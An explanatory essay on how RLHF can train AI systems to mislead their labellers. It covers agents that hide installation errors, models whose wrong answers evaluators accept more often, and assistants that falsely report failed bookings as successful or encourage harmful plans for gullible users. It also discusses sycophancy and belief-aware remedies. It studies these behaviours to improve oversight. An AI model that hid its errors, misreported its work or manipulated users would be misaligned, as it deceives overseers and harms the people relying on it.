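In these examples, the labeller's belief stays fixed while the agent changes. At 50 per cent suspicion, the CUDA agent learns to attempt every installation and hide every error, so all its silent logs conceal failures, but the labeller still believes that only half of them do.

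Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) if the labeller knows the policy exactly, understands how the environment works and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her estimate from a single log may still be wrong, but her errors cancel when averaged over all the logs that the policy produces.

In the CUDA example with even odds of success, a labeller who knows that the agent hides its errors values silence at −6. She then estimates the policy's return as 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points, which is its true return. If she knows that the agent always stops after the drivers, she values the same silence at 0, which is also correct. Honest logging now looks best, with 2.5 points. She wouldn't need to read the logs, because she could calculate each policy's expected return.

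Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The labeller would have to know what the agent would do in every situation, and revise that knowledge whenever training changed the agent. The result also fits awkwardly with a reward model that scores clips, because an identical silent log is worth 0 from one agent and −6 from another. (A less demanding remedy is to give the learner a model of the labeller's fixed belief, though some ambiguity about her values may remain.)

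Real labellers' beliefs about an agent affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller who assumes perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if its steering is imperfect. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that labellers should judge with an accurate idea of what the agent will be able to do after training.

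The cliff example shows that a complete view of the clip isn't always enough, because the labeller also has to guess what happens after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues found in a study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. A quantity like p_H may therefore depend on how developers describe the agent. Telling labellers that the agent is reliable could lower their suspicion enough for training to reward hiding errors.

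### Would other choices help?

A labeller in this model calculates an expected return over every course of events that could have produced what she saw. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this, and that in a complex environment people form beliefs about a few features instead of the whole state. A different choice rule might change the thresholds, but it would not always prevent the failure.

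They give an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, where c is the best. The actions that aim at a and b always succeed, but the one that aims at c occasionally produces a instead. Because b and c look the same to the labeller, no set of comparisons can make the learner rank c above b. If the learner infers that the appearance shared by b and c is better than a's, it aims at b, which always produces that appearance. If it infers the reverse, it aims at a. It never has a reason to aim at c, whatever rule the labeller follows.

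The small size of the examples is a more serious limitation. Each has only a few policies and lasts three steps, and the learner gets exact choice probabilities. Lang and colleagues expect the same effect in larger systems, with logs of thousands of lines. In those systems, a learner has to discover the trick from limited data, and the labeller may notice it first. The theorem describes a policy that maximises the observation return, and ordinary training may never reach such a policy.

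### Deception without intention

Like the robot hand, the agent that hides error messages doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation only by comparing the labeller's errors and the observation return under two policies.

Whether a behaviour counts as deceptive can therefore depend on the labeller. Emmons and Filan discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person who, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It seems harsh to call this robot deceptive. Emmons replied that the definition makes most sense for policies produced by an optimisation process. A single misunderstanding would not lead training to select door-opening, but if opening the door reliably earned approval, training would make it more frequent.

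Filan also questioned the comparison with the best policy. That policy might teach the labeller a great deal as a by-product, so a learner that merely taught her less could count as deceptive. Emmons said the researchers had considered letting people choose another policy for the comparison, but decided against it because the choice could change the meaning of the definition too much. He also believed the theorem would no longer hold for an arbitrary choice. The proof requires the comparison policy to have a higher true return than the learned one, and only a truly optimal policy guarantees that.

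The definition also covers events that the learner didn't cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent starts at random in a good or a bad state, and the labeller can't always tell which. Depending on the rewards, RLHF can teach the agent to give up some return to hide a bad start or to reveal a good one.

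## Evidence that trained systems mislead their labellers

Lang and colleagues trained their log-writing agents on the choices of a simulated labeller, so their results can't show whether ordinary training produces systems that fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this directly. They trained language models by RLHF, showed paid evaluators answers from before and after training, and counted how often the evaluators accepted wrong ones.

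Other researchers had already made misleading models on purpose, by prompting them to deceive, training them on malicious examples or using rewards with deliberate loopholes. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether standard training would also produce misleading models when nobody intended it to. Their measurements of people have held up better than their claim that the training was standard.

### Three rewards and two tasks

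The experiment distinguishes three rewards. The true reward records whether an answer is correct, and establishing this requires careful experts with plenty of time. The human reward records whether one person with a few minutes judges the answer correct. The policy trains only on the training reward, an automatic score that imitates the human reward.

A policy can raise the training reward without fooling anybody, for example by leaving out punctuation. A trick misleads people only if it raises the automatic score and also fools evaluators who had no part in the training.

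The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues kept only two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

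For question answering, the researchers tried two training rewards. The task-specific one was modelled on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The general one was modelled on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. For the full set of tests, the correlation with people's verdicts was 0.49.

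The 35 evaluators for question answering were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had already dismissed candidates who were careless or agreed with everything, and they paid a bonus for correct verdicts. They sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell evaluators which version of the model had produced an answer.

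### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

RLHF raised approval in all three experiments, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table gives the change in approval, in percentage points, followed by two error rates before and after training.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
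| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

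If about half the answers in that experiment were wrong, accepting an additional 24 per cent of them would have raised total approval by about 12 points. It rose by only 6, so the evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the correct answers. This rough estimate suggests that training made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than simply making every answer look better.

Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent in programming, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049) because there were only ten evaluators. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since those answering reading questions used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's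 work.

The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions sounded more relevant and its arguments no longer contained contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people check for first. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. This is close to deceptive inflation, although nobody calculated what an optimal policy would have done.

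As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and false positives increased much less than with the imitation rewards. The reward depended only on which answer the reading model chose, so the model's arguments became unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### A detector that worked on a different model

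Wen and colleagues then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could find the errors that people missed. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. That probe scored 99.3 per cent at separating flawed programs from sound ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50. On the model trained by RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even with the best of the many settings that Wen and colleagues tried.

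The two models may fail for different reasons. The sleeper agent has to recognise a trigger, which probably leaves a trace that a probe can find. A model that has learnt to write code that passes simple tests may have no internal record that a given program is wrong. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it does show that a detector's success on deliberately planted misbehaviour is poor evidence that it will work on misbehaviour that training produced by accident.

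### Missing passages and shortened problems

The dispute over these results began when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on them. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that when they reproduced the question-answering experiment, their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied by the original team already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. A model that always picks B is right about half the time, and it has to argue for B whatever the passage says.

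Chandna and colleagues traced this to the information available during training:

- **The reward model never saw the passage.** It received the question, the two options and the argument. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it had no means of checking whether the answer was right. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage when it was first learning from human verdicts.
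- **The policy saw only the beginning of the passage.** The code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question.
- **The programming task had a milder form of the same problem.** The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to check.

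The reading model therefore had little chance of improving its answers, and its reward depended on plausibility, so it could learn almost nothing except persuasive writing. Chandna and colleagues regard the first two points as major bugs and say that neither appears in the paper. This is slightly unfair about the reward model, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the training inputs and the passage isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and there is nothing in the table about shortened text.

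### One setting, run again

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward. Using roughly the original code, they also found that the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and used new prompts instructing the policy to reason before answering. In this version, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

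To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage mattered a great deal. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, did not return. Chandna and colleagues write that the problem in their simulations was "entirely due" to the missing information. This run contradicts that claim, so the choice of model or the prompts must have mattered too. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

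Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the training reward goes up and accuracy goes down. This excludes a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments grow more convincing, even though such a model could still mislead people more often, which was part of the original concern. They did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how people would have judged any of their models. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, which is partly why they tested only one setting.

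### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied that they had left the information out by design, because a person with a few minutes can't check every claim against a long text, and a reward model without the text stands in for that hurried labeller. They also pointed out that judges in earlier research on AI debate had worked without the full passage. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

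The original team said of the shortened passages that common training software cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They had never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Labellers often judge text they can't check, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analysed. But trainers who want correct answers have no reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The control run on the true reward complicates this point a little, because it raised accuracy. If it used the same shortened passages, the model must still have been able to learn something, perhaps from the wording of the options.

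The measurements of human evaluators remain valid despite the criticism. Evaluators who had the whole passage accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones, and the bugs affect only the explanation of how the trained models came to write as they did. The programming result is also more reliable than the reading result, and even the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened problems accounted for most of it. However, the training reward for programming checked only the two easiest tests, so the result shows what a model learns when the reward does not catch the same things a hurried evaluator misses.

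The figures can no longer serve as an estimate of how much a standard, competently run RLHF process misleads its labellers. Chandna and colleagues think the problems in the set-up greatly inflated the figures. They accept that there is an incentive to mislead labellers, which they call "clearly true" in theory, and say it has already caused trouble in products that learn from their users' ratings.

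### Users who reward the wrong reply

Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier helped to lead an experiment on that kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) replaced paid evaluators with users who rate the replies they receive. A language model simulated every user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely.

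In one set of conversations, the user asks the assistant to book something and the booking tool always fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a poor rating when told about it. The assistant learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as though it had never tried. The incentives match those in the example of the hidden installation errors. Here the assistant learnt such a policy within a few rounds of training, starting from a model with safety training and exploring only through random variation in its replies.

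In the other conversations, which covered personal problems, risky decisions and politics, the assistant learnt to encourage harmful plans and agree with extreme opinions. These users gave high ratings to replies that were bad for them, though most were not mistaken about what had happened. Their feedback was therefore flawed in a different way from feedback based on a false belief.

This can happen when only a few users give bad feedback. Williams and colleagues divided the users in the conversations about personal problems into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest, who did not. Each conversation began with notes on the user's character, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learnt to recognise them and behaved badly only with them.

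A small calculation shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose a harmful reply earns 3 points more than a good one from a gameable user and 3 points less from anyone else. If the model gave harmful replies to everybody, it would lose an average of

0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 points.

If the model can identify the gameable users, it gains 3 points with each of them and loses nothing with the others. On these figures, a harmful reply raises its expected score whenever it estimates a greater than one-half chance that the user is gameable, however rare such users are overall.

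The sign that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In one variation, gameable users differed only in liking red where the others liked blue, and the model learnt to use this difference faster than it learnt to use the notes about gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It made more mistakes in this variation, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

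### Filters that move the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed examples from standard safety training into every round. In the conversations about personal problems, this hardly reduced the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The tests were also weak at detecting the harm, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2 per cent of users were gameable.

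The second remedy used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was reliably best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learnt to steer users away from booking, which the filter detected less reliably. The researchers had even specified in the filter's instructions that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counts as deception. As with the agent that learnt to move its blocks a little at a time, training against an imperfect detector reinforced the behaviour that the detector missed.

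In some runs, Williams and colleagues asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but they don't treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about real people. The researchers also admit that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They wanted to show that the behaviour can arise, not how often it does. For evidence about real people they pointed to the study by Wen and colleagues, which supports them less now than it did in 2024. Some of the danger is also specific to users, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will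 judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that approval and misleading language both rose after RLHF. An evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of a model's responses, a 48 per cent increase over the baseline. In simulated marketplace conversations, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) became substantially more common. The ratings measure satisfaction, so they don't show that anyone was left with a false belief.

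### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less controlled evidence comes from a production system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

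The GPT‑4o update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release show that the same weakness can affect both training and testing. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions to it with reactions to the old one, using thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later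 called this the wrong decision. More user ratings of the same kind would probably have strengthened the case for release.

The feedback came from real users of a system that hundreds of millions of people used. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, so the claim that the thumbs-up reward contributed rests on the company's own judgement. People preferred replies that the company, and soon many users, considered bad, but the episode doesn't show them misjudging a fact. It is better evidence that training on user feedback favours short-term approval than that it teaches a model to create false beliefs.

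### How far conversation can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion directly by comparing AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

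In a later study, AI systems also influenced what people did with their money, raising real donations to a charity more than three times as effectively as professional canvassers.

These persuasion results indicate how much systems could influence people if training happens to reward it, but they don't measure how often labellers err. A policy proposal has no answer key, and someone who changes their mind about it may have good reasons. The researchers also instructed the systems to persuade, mainly by supplying information, whereas Wen and colleagues studied models that became more convincing as a by-product of training.

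Some of the AI systems' influence seems to come from how much and how fast they write. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A labeller with three minutes to read a long argument may be at a similar disadvantage, although the experiment did not test that. Knowledge of the issue helped people only a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

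## Putting the labeller's beliefs into the learning objective

When the robot hand hovered in front of the ball and the labeller approved, RLHF counted her approval in favour of hovering. But she approved because she believed the hand had grasped the ball, so her feedback was evidence that she values grasping. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attributing feedback to the behaviour the labeller believed she was judging. This requires a belief model, an explicit account of what she believes happened, given what she observed.

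### One grasp, two cameras

For example, a robot's clips might each end with an empty scene, a grasp, or a hand hovering in front of the ball. Comparisons fix values only up to a constant, so we can set the value of the empty scene to 0. We call the value of a grasp g and the value of a hover h.

From the front camera, a grasp and a hover look the same. The labeller is 80 per cent sure that she is seeing a grasp, and her feedback on this view is 0.6. (She doesn't have to state the number. With β = 1 in the Boltzmann formula, she conveys it by choosing this clip over an empty scene about 65 per cent of the time.)

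Ordinary RLHF assigns 0.6 to grasps and hovers alike, since both produce the view she scored. A learner that knows her belief treats the score as an average over what she thought might have happened:

0.8g + 0.2h = 0.6.

One equation can't determine two values. It holds if a grasp is worth 1 and a hover −1, but also if a grasp is worth 0.5 and a hover 1, which would make hovering the better behaviour. The solutions differ by multiples of (1, −4), because adding 1 to g and subtracting 4 from h changes the left-hand side by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. More front views wouldn't help the learner choose between these solutions.

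A second camera at the side shows the gap between the hand and the ball. From this view, the labeller scores a hover at −0.2. This gives the value of h, so 0.8g must be 0.64 and a grasp is worth 0.8. The learner now ranks a hover below an empty scene, although the labeller would still give it 0.6 from the front. The learner can reinterpret every front view after one clear view of the failure, so the trainers don't need a side view of every clip.

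### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues generalise this calculation. They collect the labeller's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each view and a column for each course of events. Each entry is the probability she gives to that course of events after that view. For the two cameras, B is:

| View | Empty scene | Grasp | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | 1 | 0 | 0 |
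| Front, hand at the ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side, hand short of the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives the observation return for each view, and her choices depend only on these observation returns. Without the last row, adding (0, 1, −4) to G does not change B·G. The changes to G that leave B·G the same make up the kernel of B, written ker B.

Some of these changes may be impossible, because a return is a sum of rewards over the steps of a course of events. The return map Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each course of events, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward could produce. Theorem 5.2 says that a return function G̃ fits all the labeller's choices exactly when

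G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

Treating a return as the sum of the rewards for each step can remove ambiguity from the labeller's feedback. Suppose she can't tell whether a robot waved and then grasped or grasped and then waved, and she thinks both orders equally likely. Her feedback alone would be consistent with one order being worth 100 points more than the other. But if the return is the sum of the rewards for the two steps, both orders must have the same return.

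Researchers already knew that comparisons can leave the reward for each step undetermined even when the labeller sees everything. This is harmless because every reward that fits the comparisons leads to the same best policies. Ambiguity in the return is more serious because it can change which policy is best.

### Four tests with a known belief

Lang and colleagues tried a belief-aware learner on their two installation tasks. They used the same procedure as in their simulations of ordinary RLHF, except that they also gave this learner the simulated labeller's exact beliefs.

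| Task and labeller | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Is the belief-aware policy best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Attempts it and logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Uses default logging | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Uses verbose logging | Uses default logging | Yes |

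The failure follows from the theorem. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The learner can therefore infer from the labeller's feedback only the average value of success in these two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A return function can fit that feedback while placing an arbitrarily high value on success with errors hidden, as long as it lowers the value of success with errors shown enough to keep the average the same. An agent that maximises such a return hides its errors, even though the learner's model of the labeller is perfect.

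The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. In the NumPy task, the kernel of B allows only one kind of change, and no sum of step rewards can produce it. The theory therefore accounts for two of the three successes. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one ordinary RLHF chooses.

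The labeller also underrates the successful policies. With 10 per cent trust, she underestimates default logging by 2.25 points on average, and with 90 per cent suspicion she underestimates stopping after the drivers by 5.4. If trainers asked her to compare logs from these policies with those from ordinary RLHF, she would say that belief-aware training had made the agent worse, so the trainers would need other evidence to find out that it had worked.

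### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

No trainer will know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 considers a learner that uses a slightly wrong matrix, in a case where the true matrix leaves no ambiguity. The learner chooses the return function G̃ whose predicted feedback comes closest to the real feedback. If the error in the matrix has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(‖(r(B)ᵀr(B))⁻¹‖, ‖r(B)‖).

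Here r(B) is the matrix B restricted to return functions that some reward could produce, Q is a polynomial of degree 5, and the bars denote size. The error in the inferred return therefore shrinks in proportion to ρ, which also limits how much return the learned policy can lose. But the inverse inside Q becomes very large when quite different return functions would produce nearly the same feedback.

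The example with two cameras illustrates both cases. Suppose the labeller is 80 per cent sure of a grasp from the front. If the learner assumes she is 70 per cent sure, it values a grasp at 0.94 instead of 0.8. If it assumes 90 per cent, it values a grasp at 0.69. Both errors are tolerable because the learner still values a grasp well above a hover.

If the second camera is moved so close to the first that the labeller is 78 per cent sure of a grasp from there, she scores the view at 0.58. A learner that takes her confidence to be 79 per cent infers that a grasp is worth 1 and a hover −1, which doubles the true difference. At 80 per cent, the two equations contradict each other. At 81 per cent, an error of three percentage points, the learner infers 0.2 for a grasp and 2.2 for a hover, so it wrongly prefers hovering. The theorem excludes errors like this by requiring ρ to be small enough.

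Someone also has to supply the matrix. Beliefs differ from person to person, and even a perfectly rational labeller's beliefs depend on what she expected the agent to do. Lang and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to predict these beliefs.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about a complete course of events with beliefs about features, the properties a labeller cares about. Their ontology λ gives the true strength of each feature in a course of events ξ. The feature belief function ε gives the strength that the labeller believes each feature has after she sees an observation o. She places a value on each feature, and R is the list of these values. The true return and her feedback are then

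G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying each strength by the matching value and adding up the results. The two formulas use the same R, which is why feedback on what she believed can reveal the value of what happened. This version also covers a labeller who sees everything and still misjudges it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

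In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reviews code for four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a vulnerability in one piece of code and doesn't believe any other piece contains one. Her feedback therefore gives no information about the value of vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them can fit it perfectly. Lang and Forré then add a piece of code with a vulnerability that she does notice. If she scores valid code with no other notable feature at 2, and valid code with the vulnerability she noticed at −3, then a vulnerability is worth −5. The piece whose vulnerability she missed is therefore worth −3, although she gave it 2.

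Theorem 2.11 states when this works. A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. It is enough that the true features of every course of events can be written as a weighted sum of feature beliefs:

λ(ξ) = Σ_o Z(ξ, o) ε(o).

The same weights then turn the labeller's feedback into the true return. For the two cameras, take "grasp" and "hover" as the features. The labeller's belief is (0.8, 0.2) from the front and (0, 1) from the side. A true grasp is (1, 0), which equals 1.25 times the front belief minus 0.25 times the side belief. Applying these weights to the labeller's feedback of 0.6 from the front and −0.2 from the side gives the grasp a value of 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.8, as before, even though the labeller never had a clear view of a grasp.

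The labeller may misread many cases, but she must recognise every kind of problem at least sometimes, because feedback can't show how bad a flaw is if no one can ever detect it.

Prior knowledge can make up for some missing views. Lang and Forré describe a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the labeller sees only from below. She can't distinguish a scene from its mirror image, so the learner could add a point to the reward for pressing in one position and subtract a point in the mirrored position without changing her feedback. If the learner already knows that only pressing can earn reward and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter, it can't make this change, and her feedback determines the return.

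The choice of features can also bring back the strawberry problem. Suppose the list includes both "real" and "convinces the labeller". When the labeller believes a strawberry is real, she also believes it convinces her, so her feature beliefs are (1, 1) for fruit she accepts and (0, 0) for fakes she recognises. If she scores accepted fruit at 1 and rejected fakes at 0, the learner can infer only that the two features' values add up to 1. It could assign all the value to "convinces the labeller", and a perfect fake, with true features (0, 1), would then score 1.

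Imagined cases can show the learner which feature the labeller values. If she imagines a plastic strawberry that would fool her on sight, her feature belief about it is (0, 1), meaning not real but convincing. When she scores it at 0, the learner can infer that being convincing is worth 0 and being real is worth 1.

### Substitutes for the true belief model

Nobody has a complete list of the features a labeller uses, so Lang and Forré ask what a substitute model has to get right. In their definition, one belief model covers another if, whatever values the labeller has, a single set of values for the first model's features can reproduce both the true return and her feedback.

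By Theorem 3.2, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if the covering model is complete, any values that reproduce the labeller's feedback also give the correct return, so the learner doesn't need the true model. By Theorem 3.5, a substitute model covers the true one if some linear translation from its features to the labeller's gives the right answer both for what happened and for what she believed.

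Suppose the learner represents the camera scenes by two other features, "hand in line with the ball" and "fingers touching the ball". It can translate these by setting

grasp = touching and hover = in line − touching.

From the front, the labeller's belief is 1 for "in line" and 0.8 for "touching", which corresponds to 0.8 for a grasp and 0.2 for a hover. The learner infers from her feedback that "in line" is worth −0.2 and "touching" is worth 1. A true grasp has both features, so the learner again correctly values it at 0.8, this time without a feature for hovering.

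A belief model with the single feature "goodness" achieves covering for any labeller, but it is useless because specifying that feature requires already knowing the return that the trainers wanted to infer. The method only helps if the belief model is easier to find than the labeller's values.

### An untested proposal

Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from foundation models, large networks trained on broad data. One network reads the full course of events, and its internal activity serves as λ. A second network reads what the labeller saw and should represent what she believed, so its activity serves as ε. Training then has two stages:

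1. Engineers attach a linear probe, which gives each internal feature a value, to the second network and fit its output to the labeller's feedback.
2. They move the same probe to the first network and use its output as the reward.

The second network is the difficult part. If the labeller's only disadvantage is missing information, engineers can use the same network for both jobs and give it only her observations while they fit the probe. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives no more information than the labeller had during training, and receives everything afterwards.

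If the network would understand the observations better than the labeller does, it has to be made to share her blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version saved during training.

Researchers have used linear methods to find many human concepts in the internal activity of language models, which is some evidence that such a translation could exist. But the first network must also detect the features accurately. If a proof's correctness is one of the features that matter, the network has to recognise correct proofs that the labeller can't check.

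Prompting may also change what a network writes without changing its internal features. Lang and Forré cite earlier work in which researchers could sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's internal activity even when its output was false. That would help with lie detection, but it would be a problem for this proposal, which needs the activity to reflect the labeller's mistake. Another study trained a model to predict human behaviour in experiments and found that the model's internal activity could help predict people's brain activity in the same tasks.

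Comparisons are also a problem because they determine feedback only up to a constant, and when the features come from a neural network, this constant can distort the inferred return instead of dropping out. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, and they call the construction of the second network the most speculative part of their proposal.

### Mistakes about how the world works

A labeller can see a clip clearly and still have a false belief about what the actions in it would normally lead to. Researchers studied this problem in learning from demonstrations before they studied it in RLHF. Suppose a person steers a boat onto rocks because he thought the current was weaker than it was. A learner that assumes he understood the current will infer that he wanted to hit the rocks. If it instead accounts for his mistake, it can work out where the boat would have gone in the weaker current and infer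 that he wanted to go there.

Dandekar and colleagues describe several versions of this idea. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine suggest that people act poorly because they misunderstand how the environment responds, and give an algorithm for estimating those misunderstandings. Gong and Zhang (2020) infer a person's reward function and beliefs about the environment together. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) aim to separate a person's goals from their possibly mistaken beliefs about what follows an action. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report that human irrationality can make rewards easier to infer if the learner models it correctly.

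### What the labeller expects of the agent

Dandekar and colleagues' own model puts the labeller's expectations of the agent into the choice formula, by assuming that she imagines a policy it will follow after training. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action and then follow the imagined policy than to follow the imagined policy from the start. If A(a) is the total advantage of the actions in clip a, with later steps counting for less, then

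P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · (A(a) − A(b))).

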